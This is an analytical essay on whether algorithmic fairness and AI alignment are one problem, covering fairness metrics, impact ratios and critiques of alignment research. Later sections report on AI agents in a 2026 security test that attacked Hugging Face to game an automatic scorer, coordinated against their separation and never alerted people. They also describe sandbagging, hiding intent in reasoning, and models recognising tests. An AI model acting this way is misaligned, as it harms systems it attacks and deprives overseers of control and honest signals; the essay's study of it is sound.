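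The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. A developer may guarantee that a risk score treats two races equally, but if judges follow the score only sometimes, the guarantee doesn't cover who goes to jail. At the hospital Obermeyer studied, doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

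Alignment researchers have made this error too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) looked for real failures that fitted three of the five problems in the 2016 cleaning-robot paper. One of its examples of dangerous experimentation was an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". An alignment researcher might call the accident a case of absent supervision, which fits well enough but leaves out what the investigators thought was the cause.

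A few hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, but Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) made a similar complaint in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* about research on misalignment in general, which they thought concentrated on single pieces of technology. Raji and Dobbe draw a more modest conclusion than Christian. They want AI safety to be framed more widely, to include organisations and the people affected, but they don't claim that the two fields are one.

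Programmers like reusable code, and some fairness researchers have built "fair" wrappers to go round any classifier. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, because a definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit bail. Alignment researchers fall into the same trap on a larger scale when they give a general-purpose model one course of training and developers then use it to screen accountants, write code and answer medical questions. Unlike the wrappers, a language model can read a description of its setting and adjust, but somebody still has to test whether it adjusts correctly in each setting.

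The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can fully capture a social idea. Disparate treatment, for instance, depends on an employer's reason for firing somebody, and a formula based only on outcomes leaves the reason out. People also disagree about what is fair and change their minds. Alignment researchers fall only partly into this trap. They know that a reward is an incomplete statement of what people want, which is why they tell stories like the one about the boat, but they often respond by looking for a better reward. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the field for its emphasis on mathematical objectives, and Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar complaint. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that adding up everybody's preferences isn't enough, and that people have to agree on the principles through politics.

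New software also changes the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness may come to think of sentencing mainly as a way to prevent new crimes, and give less weight to rehabilitation. Alignment research on side effects deals with a small part of this. Researchers compare the world after a robot acts with the world as it would otherwise have been, and penalise irreversible changes. The penalty discourages a household robot from breaking a vase, but it doesn't help researchers predict which tasks people will stop doing themselves. An off switch is also of little use if people stop paying attention. In 2016 the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died when the car hit a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes.

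Finally, researchers may fall into the solutionism trap, the assumption that the answer has to be technical. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles, and it was shut down before any doctor used it with actual patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks are poorly suited to machine learning. Much technical alignment research makes the same mistake by assuming that companies will build the system. The criticism applies less to alignment researchers as a community, because some of the most prominent backed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to stop training larger models.

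### Whether a shared description means shared remedies

To say that fairness and alignment both involve the pursuit of a proxy may be true and still give little help with either, because the same description fits so many other failures. Schools that teach to the test pursue a proxy, and so do banks that pay staff for every account they open, but nobody concludes from this that education and banking are one problem.

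The remedies do differ. Those that Gabriel and Ghazavi describe for reward gaming include keeping an agent uncertain about its true reward, so that it has a reason to consult people, and having it pick at random from the good outcomes instead of pursuing the best one, which weakens the search. Neither would have helped a patient whose illness the health algorithm underrated, because that algorithm had no actions to choose between. A better label removed most of its bias, but an agent with a better reward can still search for any remaining gap between that reward and what people intended. Some harms that alignment researchers fear also involve no failed proxy, because they would come from systems that are very good at doing what their owners want.

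People who hold the one-problem view can reply that some remedies overlap. Gabriel and Ghazavi also mention giving an agent richer data so that it depends less on one faulty signal, and the new health label did something similar by adding illness to cost. For both kinds of system, people also have to find the fault before they can choose a remedy, by stating the aim separately from the measure and checking where the two diverge, and for whom. This is a good argument for a common method of diagnosis, but the remedies can still differ. Gabriel and Ghazavi themselves say that autonomy creates new difficulties, since a system that learns its own solutions can surprise its designers.

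An agent can need both remedies at once. The hiring assistant might rank accountants by how closely they resemble people the firm has hired before, a biased proxy like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. It might also learn to overstate salaries because more candidates then accept interviews. A better label would improve the ranking, but to prevent the overstatement, the firm would have to limit or check what the agent tells people.

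## The case that fairness metrics fail for general-purpose models

Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the health algorithm because it had one purpose and a known set of patients, and a general-purpose model has neither. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (large language models), Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go through the field's formal definitions of fairness and argue that none of them works for such a model, because some lose their meaning and others are too hard to satisfy in practice. Fairness researchers already knew that several of these definitions conflict, so a system usually has to give up some of them. Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that a general-purpose model can't properly satisfy even one.

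The claim that fairness metrics fail for general-purpose models is compatible with language models passing bias tests. Most such tests look for associations, such as whether a model completes a sentence about a woman's job differently from one about a man's. A model could show no difference on any of these tests and still be unfair, because the tests cover few real uses and hardly anyone thinks that equal results for two groups are enough to make a decision fair.

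### Removing sensitive attributes from text

The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness, which counts a system as fair if its inputs leave out sensitive attributes such as sex or race. The developer of a lending model can meet this definition by deleting the column that records each applicant's sex. In 2019, after married couples noticed that wives with an Apple Card had much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs defended itself in this way, saying it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

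Free text has no column of sensitive attributes to delete. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Other clues are harder to spot, such as how often people use the word "I", which varies with their social status. Language models can easily use such clues to guess personal characteristics from somebody's Reddit profile. Even if a developer tried to remove all these clues, outsiders couldn't confirm that it had succeeded, because developers publish little about their training data.

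This argument is convincing, but losing unawareness as a standard matters little, because it was already a weak standard for simpler systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that deleting a protected attribute leaves the other features that encode it. A firm could hide names and photographs from the hiring agent, but the agent would still see that a candidate had attended a women's college.

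Unawareness may not even be desirable. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count any difference in how groups are treated as a fault. Yet a synagogue may legally prefer Jewish candidates for an executive director, and an employer who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half calling for two groups to be treated differently and half for them to be treated the same. They tested whether ten models noticed differences that mattered and avoided drawing distinctions elsewhere. They found that existing ways of reducing bias could make a model ignore relevant differences.

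### Fairness to the people who produce the content

Search engines affect the people who make web pages as well as those who read them, so researchers ask whether producers get a fair share of exposure. This may mean an equal share or one that reflects how relevant their pages are. The same question makes sense for a chatbot when a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user may visit the shops it names. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer with information from websites without sending the user to any of them.

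In that case, no website gets any exposure, so a measure of equal exposure would give a perfect score. The measure compares producers with one another, but their grievance is now against the company that profits from their work. Anthis and colleagues suggest counting the company as another stakeholder. The old metric is useless for such answers, but people can still ask whether the company should pay or credit its sources. The metric still suits the hiring agent, which resembles the coffee-shop case because candidates write the profiles and the agent decides whose names the manager sees.

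### What group criteria require

The best-known definitions of fairness compare groups. Suppose a system decides whether to pass each applicant for an accounting job, and each applicant either would or wouldn't do the job well. Three common criteria require the following:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | What a tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who pass | Everyone's group and decision |
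| Equalised odds | The share who pass among those who would do the job well, and the share who pass among those who wouldn't | Also how every applicant would have done |
| Calibration, in a simple form | The share who do the job well among those who pass | Everyone's group and decision, and how those who passed did |

All three need a population, meaning a definite set of applicants. The last two also need an outcome. The result for calibration in this form also depends on the base rate, which is the share of each group that would do the job well. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) points out that such measures assume that a system sorts people into classes and that somebody can count the members of each group in each class. A model that passes or fails a résumé does sort people, so the paper goes too far in saying that the assumption doesn't hold for language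 models. But the assumption fails for much of what people ask these models to do, such as writing a fairytale, which doesn't involve sorting anyone.

Even when a model does sort people, its fairness score depends on which people it sorts. Suppose a model passes every applicant with a bookkeeping certificate. In one city, half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants have the certificate, so both groups pass at the same rate. In another city, 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women have it. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the model is the same, and that is well below 0.8, the customary warning threshold in the United States. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on.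 A court can check a risk score on its own defendants, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such local population to test.

Other definitions have similar problems. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to define similarity. Years of experience might matter when a model screens applicants for an accounting job but not when it answers a medical question. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if, say, their sex had been different. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't fully test this, because a person of another sex might have had a different career. A tester would need to know what causes what in every setting where people use the model.

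Another approach is to build fair representations, where the aim is to encode each person so that nobody can recover the sensitive attribute. Researchers removed a gender dimension from the numerical representations of words, but later work found that this mostly hid the bias, because words with similar associations still clustered together. Even successful removal would cause problems for a general-purpose model. A lender may want to leave out a borrower's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to remove the information for one task and keep it for the next, which methods at the time couldn't do reliably.

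### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants to check only 20 uses of a model in 30 countries, which makes 600 settings. If the developer divides people by sex (two categories), ethnicity (five), age (four), religion (six), and disability (two), there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 480 groups in each setting, or 288,000 combinations of group and setting.

Each combination needs many decisions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50 and 40 per cent in two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about 385 people in each group. Across all the combinations, that comes to about 111 million decisions, and the developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

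Most of this total comes from combining the attributes. If the developer checked each attribute separately, it would have 19 groups instead of 480 and need about 4.4 million decisions, but it could miss a problem that affects only, say, older women of one ethnic group. A tester who uses real applicants can't produce more of them, and two thousand applicants spread over 480 groups would leave about four in each. Ferrara shows that the standard metrics often flag noise as unfairness in groups this small, and proposes tests that adjust to group size and identify where there is too little data to find anything.

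A company with enough computers could make 111 million calls to a model, but it would find it much harder to write realistic cases for every country, decide what fair treatment means in each, and learn how the people in the cases would have turned out. Human judgement is scarcer than computing, so evaluators need to choose carefully which settings to test. *HALF* (2025) sorts nine areas of use into three tiers by the harm that bias could do, and gives recruitment, medicine and law three times the weight of news summaries and general-purpose chatbots. Rationing effort by potential harm is sensible, but people also ask general-purpose chatbots medical and legal questions, so putting those chatbots in the lowest tier is hard to defend.

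### Whether "intractable" means impossible

Anthis and colleagues put "impossibility" in their title but often use the weaker word "intractable" in the text. They acknowledge that they didn't derive their claims mathematically and that new definitions made for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. Wang and colleagues' measures are a small example of such definitions. Anthis and colleagues also leave open how far a model could satisfy the existing definitions. This matters in practice because the American warning sign is an impact ratio below 0.8, which a model can avoid without exact equality.

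The arguments also differ in strength. Removing every trace of sex or nationality from the training text would make the text useless. Testing every setting takes a lot of work, which better tools could reduce. But no amount of testing would establish the selection rate of a general-purpose model as such, because the term has no meaning until someone specifies who is applying for what.

This last problem largely disappears once a firm uses the model for a specific task. Suppose a firm's hiring agent considers 600 people who applied for accounting jobs over a year, and passes 20 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.6, meaning the agent passed women at 60 per cent of the rate for men. The firm can check that claim and has reason to investigate, even though "this model is unfair to women" is still too vague to check.

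Fairness metrics can still be hard to apply when an agent has a specific job, such as hiring. If the agent searches the web instead of sorting applications, the firm can't list the people the agent might have considered. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job, so equalised odds remain hard to measure, as they were for detained defendants. The firm may also change its instructions, or the developer may replace the model, during the period being measured, so the figures combine results from two different systems. A firm that hires one accountant has too few cases to measure fairness at all. The agent's vendor could pool the records of many firms, but a pooled average might hide a firm where the agent behaves badly.

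The argument therefore refutes claims that a general-purpose model is fair, but it is a much weaker objection to measuring deployed systems, which Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend. The argument is also relevant to alignment. They mention critics of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, who argued that developers can't guarantee the safety of models that other people will modify and use in unexpected ways. The comparison works better for some risks than for others. A tester who doesn't know who will use a model can still find out whether it can break into a particular piece of software, but not whether it will give women a fair chance at a job.

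### Dividing the duties

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness, like safety, emerges when people use a model rather than being built into it. They therefore oppose a blanket rule that a model's outputs must meet the 0.8 ratio. Instead, they divide the work of investigating each setting between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own operations. Providers should disclose whom they supply and help researchers learn how development choices affect fairness later. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should share information about their users and how the product adapts to them, and should test for unfair effects.

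Anthis and colleagues also want developers to share data on how people use their models. Such sharing is essential for the hiring agent, because the vendor may know which applicants the agent rejected, but only the employer knows how its hires performed. But disclosure can be a weak remedy. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee accountability, and a rejected accountant gains little from a report that nobody has to act on. A numerical threshold is cruder, but a regulator can enforce it. The objection that the context is unknown also no longer applies when the threshold covers a single kind of deployment, such as hiring.

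### Fairness towards the chatbot's own user

Developers can test one form of fairness without knowing every use of a model. OpenAI calls it first-person fairness, meaning fairness toward the person talking to the chatbot. The company's researchers studied whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name, covering 66 tasks, two genders, four racial and ethnic groups and six language models, mainly in English.

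This approach does not need an outcome. The tester only compares the fairytales that the model writes for different names, so nobody has to decide which fairytale is correct. OpenAI routinely runs a version of this test. It appears in the 2026 safety documents for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it is the only test under the bias heading in the GPT-5.6 document. The user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request. GPT-4o, an older model, rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reports that these ratings were consistent with human ratings.

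The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That correction is rough, because a newer model may have different weaknesses that prompts chosen for GPT-4o-mini don't reveal.

Using GPT-4o as a judge is an example of the AI-assisted testing that Anthis and colleagues recommend to cover more settings, though they warn that a model may share the blind spots of the system it is checking. The tested model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI found that on some alignment tests GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded, but it hardly ever did so in simulations of ordinary use. If models do this in fairness tests too, their answers may look better than the ones users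 get.

First-person fairness also leaves out most of the people agents affect. The hiring agent's user is the manager. The agent could serve managers called Brian and Ashley equally well while rejecting every accountant called Ashley.

### Narayanan's doubts about the programme

Fairness metrics may be inadequate even where they can be calculated. In a Princeton lecture, *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, Narayanan (2022) described how co-writing a textbook on fairness and machine learning left him disillusioned with quantitative methods. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further, arguing that it is a mistake to treat fairness as a property of an algorithm, because what matters is the whole decision-making system, including the officials who use the algorithm and people's chances to appeal.

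Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to locking up defendants for crimes they might commit in future. In hiring, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts good work. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, the same recording scored much higher with a bookshelf added to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still be worthless. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, and a metric that compares applicants for one job can't detect that.

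Narayanan limits the essay to systems that make decisions, so it applies to the hiring agent but not to a chatbot that writes fairytales. The essay weakens the contrast Anthis and colleagues draw between general-purpose models and older ones because, if Narayanan is right, a metric never established that a bail algorithm was fair either. Narayanan still accepts metrics as diagnostics and credits public scrutiny with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

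The health algorithm supports this more moderate position. Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias with statistics, but only by checking the scores against patients' illnesses as well as their costs. An employer could similarly check whether the accountants its agent selects do the job better than those it finds by other means. If they don't, the employer has little reason to put applicants through the process, even if men and women pass at the same rate.

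## Two cases for keeping the fields apart

Both Narayanan and Anthis et al. doubt that fairness metrics can do what people expect of them. Other writers raise objections that would hold even if the metrics worked perfectly. One objection, from alignment research, is that a remedy for unfairness can make a powerful system more dangerous. Critics of alignment object instead that the field studies a model's character when it should study the company that sells the model.

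### Three meanings of "alignment"

According to Jha and colleagues, researchers use "alignment" for three aims. One is task reliability, which means that a system does what its developers or users want. By this standard, any answer short of the best possible one is a misalignment, and a hiring agent that makes up an accountant's qualifications is badly misaligned.

Social judiciousness applies to a system together with the people and institutions around it. The system fails if it creates, continues or worsens an undesirable social trend. A hiring agent could please every manager who used it and still fail by keeping older people out of accountancy. Most fairness research aims for social judiciousness.

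Takeover avoidance concerns the goals of very capable systems. Researchers who pursue it fear that future systems will be smarter than people, have goals that conflict with human interests, and hide those goals until nobody can interfere. This is the original meaning of "AI alignment", a phrase that first appeared in such work around 2016.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress towards one of these aims can set back another. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if its users become addicted or polarised. That conflict is unsurprising, but it is less obvious why work on social judiciousness would ever make a takeover more likely.

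### Remedies that make a model more capable

Some harms from AI come from incompetence, as when a predictive policing program learns shallow or biased associations from its data. Others come from misdirected competence, when a system is good at doing something people don't want. An AI takeover could only come from misdirected competence, because an incompetent system couldn't carry one out.

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. People who worry about misinformation want developers to reduce it, but people who worry about takeover may object, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent and may also better understand its own situation, including how its developers check it. A misaligned model could use that knowledge to evade the checks or to deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Jha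 and colleagues say that someone focused on takeover might want specific countermeasures first, but they don't conclude that developers should leave hallucinations alone.

Their second example is a chatbot that agrees too readily and so encourages a user's pseudoscientific theory. A developer could give the model better access to facts so that it pushes back. That again makes the model better informed, and it gives the company more power to overrule what its users believe. But if the chatbot never pushes back, the user will probably go on believing the theory.

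Developers can also train a model to keep objectionable text out of its chain of thought. Jha and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who warn that this can teach a model to hide its intent. If the hiring agent's developer trained it to stop writing stereotypes in its reasoning, the agent might keep rejecting the same people, and its reasoning would no longer contain the evidence.

No one knows how often these conflicts occur. Jha and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether reducing hallucination measurably improves the abilities a model would need for scheming. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models accurate, whatever fairness researchers ask for. The argument applies only to remedies that work by making the model more capable, and many fairness remedies add no capability. The new label for the health algorithm made it somewhat worse at finding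 expensive patients, and giving rejected applicants a right of appeal doesn't change the model.

Jha and colleagues recommend less than a complete separation. They want conferences to have separate tracks and reviewers for the different aims, and they call Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the two literatures premature. They also worry about regulators, because the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but its auditing provisions don't distinguish between the aims. An official worried about demographic bias might therefore end up with a test of whether a model can copy itself without help. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several aims.

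### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of misdirected competence in AI agents. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to pass tasks they hadn't properly solved.

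The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR saw no agent conclude that its instructions were meant to include the attack. One agent refused to take part. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but continued the rest of its attack. Such hesitation rarely made any difference. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

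No agent alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts for cases where an agent had considered doing so and found between three and six. In some of these, the agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and in others that it had no way to report, though none looked for one.

These findings support Jha and colleagues' distinction, because a remedy for ignorance would have done little to stop agents that could already state the rule they were breaking. But ignorance did contribute to the attack. The agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had obtained within hours. If they had known this, they might have cheated on the test without attacking Hugging Face.

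The findings are also weaker evidence about takeover than about misdirected competence. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade people. METR couldn't rule out stronger cases, partly because it had to rely on what it calls "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the material.

### Harmful systems that worked as intended

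Fairness researchers have something to say about competent systems because they haven't dealt only with incompetent ones. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that social harms can come from systems that work well, including those that powerful people use to manipulate others. The health algorithm, which partly served its buyers, is another example.

One of their own examples, facial recognition, shows the same conflict between remedies within fairness research. Researchers found racial bias in facial recognition products, including IBM's, and IBM had tested facial recognition with the New York police. Training on more varied photographs would reduce false matches for people with darker skin, but it would also give the police a better tool for watching them. A fairness researcher who objects to the surveillance therefore can't settle for greater accuracy and has to ask whether the police should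 have the tool.

That experience is relevant to agents, with one large difference. Somebody wanted the police to have facial recognition, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted an attack on Hugging Face. If the problem is an owner's purpose, a law can forbid it. The law can also punish carelessness when an agent does something its developer never wanted, but the developer still has to find out how to prevent it. Alignment researchers have good reason to treat prevention as a separate technical problem.

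### The critics' argument about power

Critics of alignment think this division of work lets developers off too lightly. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities or better. They trace the ambition to overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. According to the summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, they hold that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps those responsible evade accountability.

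Gebru discussed the appeal of these ideas to rich people in a public conversation with Torres, published in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She thinks the ideas give a billionaire a reason to worry about saving humanity and to treat racial discrimination in the billionaire's own factory as a small concern. She also said that OpenAI had announced a large alignment group while workers in Kenya were filtering ChatGPT's output. One of them had told a reporter that five months of the work left him in such a mental state that he lost his family.

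In a 2023 essay, which OODA Loop reposted, Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical, and contrasted fantasies of all-powerful machines with harms that people were already suffering. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. If that is right, alignment researchers have no single technology to align.

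Jessica Dai's argument in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, is more about commerce. Bostrom defined alignment as making AI systems pursue what the people building them want to achieve. Dai points out that those people are mostly private companies, which need products that customers will buy. Their main alignment method is to collect judgements of which answers are more helpful, harmless and honest, and train the chatbot towards the preferred ones. Dai compares this to a focus group. It suits a product well, but it deals poorly with disagreement about values and may only teach a chatbot to sound good. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, each produced a shy, diligent girl called Mei.

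Dai also argues that every route to an AI catastrophe requires people to hand consequential decisions or resources to algorithms. Warnings about extremely capable AI can encourage this by persuading people that the systems are fit to decide.

On this view, fairness researchers who lend their methods to a company's alignment team may only be helping it improve a product and call the result safety. Still, Dai urges people who fear catastrophe to learn from those who have studied algorithms in courts and hospitals. Dai considers alignment research worth pursuing, but objects to relying on the companies that profit.

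The historical part of Gebru and Torres's argument can't prove much. An idea with ugly origins may still be correct, and many people who worry about losing control of AI have no attachment to the movements Gebru and Torres describe. Their complaint about accountability is stronger because anyone can check it against what companies do. It also doesn't depend on how capable AI is, since companies are either imposing defective products on people who had no say or, if the systems work well enough to be powerful, a few companies control that power.

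### The claim that AI doesn't work

Some critics also say that AI's abilities are exaggerated. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made this claim most carefully in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a system marketed as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a trial with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

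Raji and colleagues sorted such cases by cause. Some systems were given an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had faulty designs, broke down in use, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Because the researchers selected cases of failure, their study can't show what share of AI systems fail, but it shows that buyers and officials often use broken ones.

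They also thought that fairness researchers took too much for granted. A researcher who looks for the best compromise between fairness and accuracy assumes that the unmodified system is accurate. They thought alignment researchers made a bigger assumption, because anyone who fears that a machine will pursue the wrong objective too well must suppose that the industry can build machines that pursue any stated objective. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature".

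The attack on Hugging Face showed that judgement to be wrong. Some critics have adjusted their position. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, a 2026 essay, grants that the models can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but maintains that the older criticisms still apply. Others have changed their views less. In May, Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) still dismissed concern about extinction as "doomerism". In an undated series of posts, Bender calls it "wishcasting" when people point to scientific results outside their own fields that have been marketed as the work of "AI". It is sensible to distrust marketing, but AI systems have now produced mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step, and those are correct however they are advertised.

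A narrower version of Raji and colleagues' claim is still sound. A model that can prove theorems can't tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, because the photograph doesn't contain that information. Similarly, an agent's skill at programming doesn't show that it can predict which accountant will do the job well. Employers may forget to check whether it can, since people tend to trust a system that has impressed them at something else.

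Gebru and Torres's practical advice also doesn't depend on AI being weak. In an abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety, so they urge researchers to work on defined tasks. Anthis and colleagues reached a similar position about fairness. But defining the task may not be enough for agents. OpenAI's agents had a defined task with a score, and they went outside the task to improve the score.

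### Who answers for the attack

The critics' argument about power applies to the Hugging Face incident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the attack. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that both absolves OpenAI and advertises its products.

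OpenAI's own account supports much of this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until about a week after it happened. The agents were running without the same safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

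Calling such an event "misalignment" can hide these failures. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that unless people specify the intended behaviour in advance, they can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. Under negligence law, courts instead judge an action by what was knowable at the time, so here they would look at the early signals.

The choice of words matters less than some critics suggest. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) argues that words such as "rogue" and "conspiring" make readers forget OpenAI's part in what happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose post about the agents prompted this criticism, replied that some behaviour is hard to understand without concepts such as intention. Patel has a point, because describing what the agents were trying to do helps engineers predict what similar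 agents will try next, and it doesn't excuse the people who left them unwatched.

Khlaaf may well be right that better containment would have prevented this attack, but containment is less useful for agents at work. A hiring agent has to search the web and write to strangers, so the firm can't isolate it and has to rely partly on how it behaves when it can't find a suitable accountant. The model's character therefore matters even to someone who holds the company responsible for everything the model does.

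Outsiders can learn about the model's behaviour more easily than the company's. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its decisions during drafting and editing were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The public now has a detailed account of how the agents reasoned, but it has to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn why the company took so long to notice them.

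## Measuring disparate impact in what agents do

People can measure an agent's behaviour even if they disagree about whom to blame for it. To measure discrimination, fairness researchers mostly use the impact ratio and the paired test. Both come from the study of human employers, and they are easy to apply at some steps of the hiring agent's work and nearly impossible to apply at others.

### The impact ratio

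Suppose the hiring agent considers 100 men and 100 women for accounting jobs, and advances 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio is 42 per cent divided by 60 per cent, or 0.70. This is below the American warning threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. The agent would have had to advance six more women to reach that threshold.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) point out that one of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), has called it "merely a rule of thumb". They think machine-learning researchers give it too much weight.

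The rule ignores how many people are involved. If the agent had considered ten men and ten women and advanced six men and four women, the ratio would be 0.67 and the rule would flag it, but advancing just one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. With 10,000 of each and pass rates of 60 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women, the ratio is also 0.83. The rule doesn't flag this gap, although 1,000 fewer women advance and chance can't plausibly explain it. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds both for flagging gaps in small samples that could be due to chance and for missing real gaps in large ones.

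The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or rejection rates. A screener that passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women easily meets the rule, with a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men. A process with several cuts can also pass the rule at each cut and fail it overall. If an agent keeps women at 0.9 times the rate of men in four successive cuts, the final ratio is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

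Even a well-measured ratio doesn't show why the groups differ. The agent might react to women's names, or it might require a certificate that fewer women have.

### The paired test

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave the résumés names common among white or Black Americans, so the two sets of applicants were equally qualified on average. Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.67. Since qualifications were balanced, the employers' response to the names must have caused the difference.

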